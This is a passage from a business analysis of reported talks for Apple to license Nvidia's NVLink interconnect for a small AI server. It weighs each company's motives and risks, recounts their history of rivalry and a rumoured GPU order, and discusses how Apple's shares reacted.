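Apple's server would add almost nothing to these sums. If Apple sold 40,000 four-chip servers a year and paid Nvidia $1,000 for the NVLink parts on each chip, Nvidia would receive $160 million a year, about as much as its data-centre business takes in every three and a half hours. TradingPedia's description of Apple as a potentially significant new volume customer would be accurate only if Apple also put NVLink in its own data centres or bought large numbers of switches.

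Nvidia's stronger motive is to remain necessary when other companies design their own processors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are developing chips to reduce their costs and their dependence on Nvidia's GPUs, according to Network World. NVLink Fusion lets Nvidia earn money from a system even when the customer has replaced Nvidia's GPUs. Network World also describes the programme as a way to tie customers to Nvidia, since NVLink Fusion will not connect to AMD's processors.

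On the November earnings call, an analyst asked Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, whether the company would accept lower profits to defend its market share against these chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Kress largely avoided the question. Nvidia could usefully cite Apple in reply. Apple has a strong chip-design team and a seat on the board of the rival UALink standard, so its choice of NVLink might influence other companies.

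The server could also take sales from Nvidia. Apple's intended customers might otherwise buy a rack server, a DGX Spark or the more powerful DGX Station, a desktop AI computer that Nvidia (2026) has introduced in a Windows version. Nvidia earns far more from selling a whole computer than it would from supplying the link inside Apple's.

Whether this matters depends on what Apple would do without NVLink. If Apple would build the server anyway with PCIe or Ethernet, Nvidia would lose the same sales either way and could at least earn money from the link. If Apple would cancel the server, Nvidia would be helping to create a competitor. Apple would probably build it anyway, because it has several workable alternatives for connecting two or four chips. Kress also said in November that demand for Nvidia's products exceeds what it can supply, so a product as small as Apple's server poses little threat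 for now.

### What Apple would gain and what it would risk

Using NVLink would mainly save Apple time. Its current servers are reportedly struggling, and Baltra is late. Few engineers can design fast links, and Apple would otherwise need them for the M8 Ultra as well. With NVLink, Apple could concentrate on the processor, MLX and customer support, which would probably affect sales more than designing its own link.

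But Apple has spent years trying to rely less on Nvidia. In December 2024 The Information reported that Apple mostly rented Nvidia chips from Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies instead of buying them in bulk as its peers did, and that it had rented Google's chips to train some of its largest models. The article attributed this partly to frugality and partly to Apple's wish to own its most important technology. In July 2026 Apple was looking for chip companies to buy, which was also meant to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Looking to Acquire AI Chip Companies* (2026).

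The discussions about NVLink, reported two months later, don't necessarily contradict that policy. Apple would depend on Nvidia much less if it bought only a link and did the AI calculations on its own chips, because Nvidia's GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At the rack price Loop Capital estimated, each GPU's share is more than $50,000. If NVLink helped Apple build servers that could do the work it now sends to Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud, Apple's total spending on Nvidia might fall.

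But depending on Nvidia for NVLink would be awkward, because Apple can't remove the link from a chip it has already designed, whereas it can move work on rented servers between cloud companies fairly quickly. Nvidia would also control the supply of an essential part for a product that competes with its own. It could raise the price for the next generation, and it has already told investors that it plans to revise its prices in the year beginning in February 2027 to recover higher costs. If NVLink parts ran short, Nvidia might keep them for its own systems.

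Nvidia would also learn something about Apple's plans, because the two companies would have to agree on interfaces, quantities and dates long before the server went on sale. According to dientuungdung.vn, Apple has reportedly limited this kind of exposure on Baltra by dividing the work so that each partner sees only part of the design. It could do much the same with Nvidia's finished chiplet, but less easily with NVLink-C2C, which would be part of Apple's own die.

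A four-chip server would let Apple test the arrangement with Nvidia fairly cheaply. If the server sold poorly or Nvidia proved a difficult partner, Apple would lose the cost of the project and some credibility with business customers. The iPhone brought in $57.6 billion in the September quarter, so the financial loss would hardly affect the company, and Apple could abandon the server as easily as it did the Xserve.

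### The old quarrel and the rumoured order

Tom's Hardware calls Apple and Nvidia "historically bitter rivals". Slashdot's *How Apple Developed an Nvidia Allergy*, a summary of the same article from December 2024, traces the hostility to a 2001 meeting where Jobs accused Nvidia of copying technology from Pixar, the animation studio he then controlled. In 2008 Nvidia supplied faulty graphics chips for MacBooks. Apple had to extend the laptops' warranties, and Nvidia did not fully compensate it.

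This history probably matters little now, because Apple has new leaders and has since trusted Nvidia's GPUs with its users' private AI requests. The faulty chips still illustrate a risk of using another company's parts, because customers would expect Apple to repair a server even if Apple hadn't made the part that failed.

A 2025 report suggested that Apple had already become a large direct customer of Nvidia. Ananda Baruah, an analyst at Loop Capital, cited supply-chain sources for an Apple order worth about $1 billion. The order would have covered up to 250 GB300 NVL72 systems, or 18,000 GPUs, with Dell and Super Micro as likely suppliers. Nvidia was promoting these systems for reasoning models, but heise online pointed out that Apple did not yet use such models and had no chatbot of its own at the time.

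Neither company has confirmed the order. Apple later decided to run its most demanding requests in Google's data centres, which makes it seem less likely that Apple had 250 suitable racks of its own, although it could have bought them for training. Even if Apple did order finished Nvidia systems, that would not show that it wanted to put NVLink in a product with its own chips.

### The reaction of investors

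Apple's shares fell at first when The Information published its story, then recovered to trade 1.08% higher at $334.93 before the market opened, according to NDTV Profit. Relatively few people trade at that hour, and prices can move for many reasons. A 1.08% rise adds more than $50 billion to the value of a company worth about $5 trillion. Selling 40,000 servers a year at $100,000 each would take over twelve years to bring in that much revenue, so the rise almost certainly reflected more than the server.
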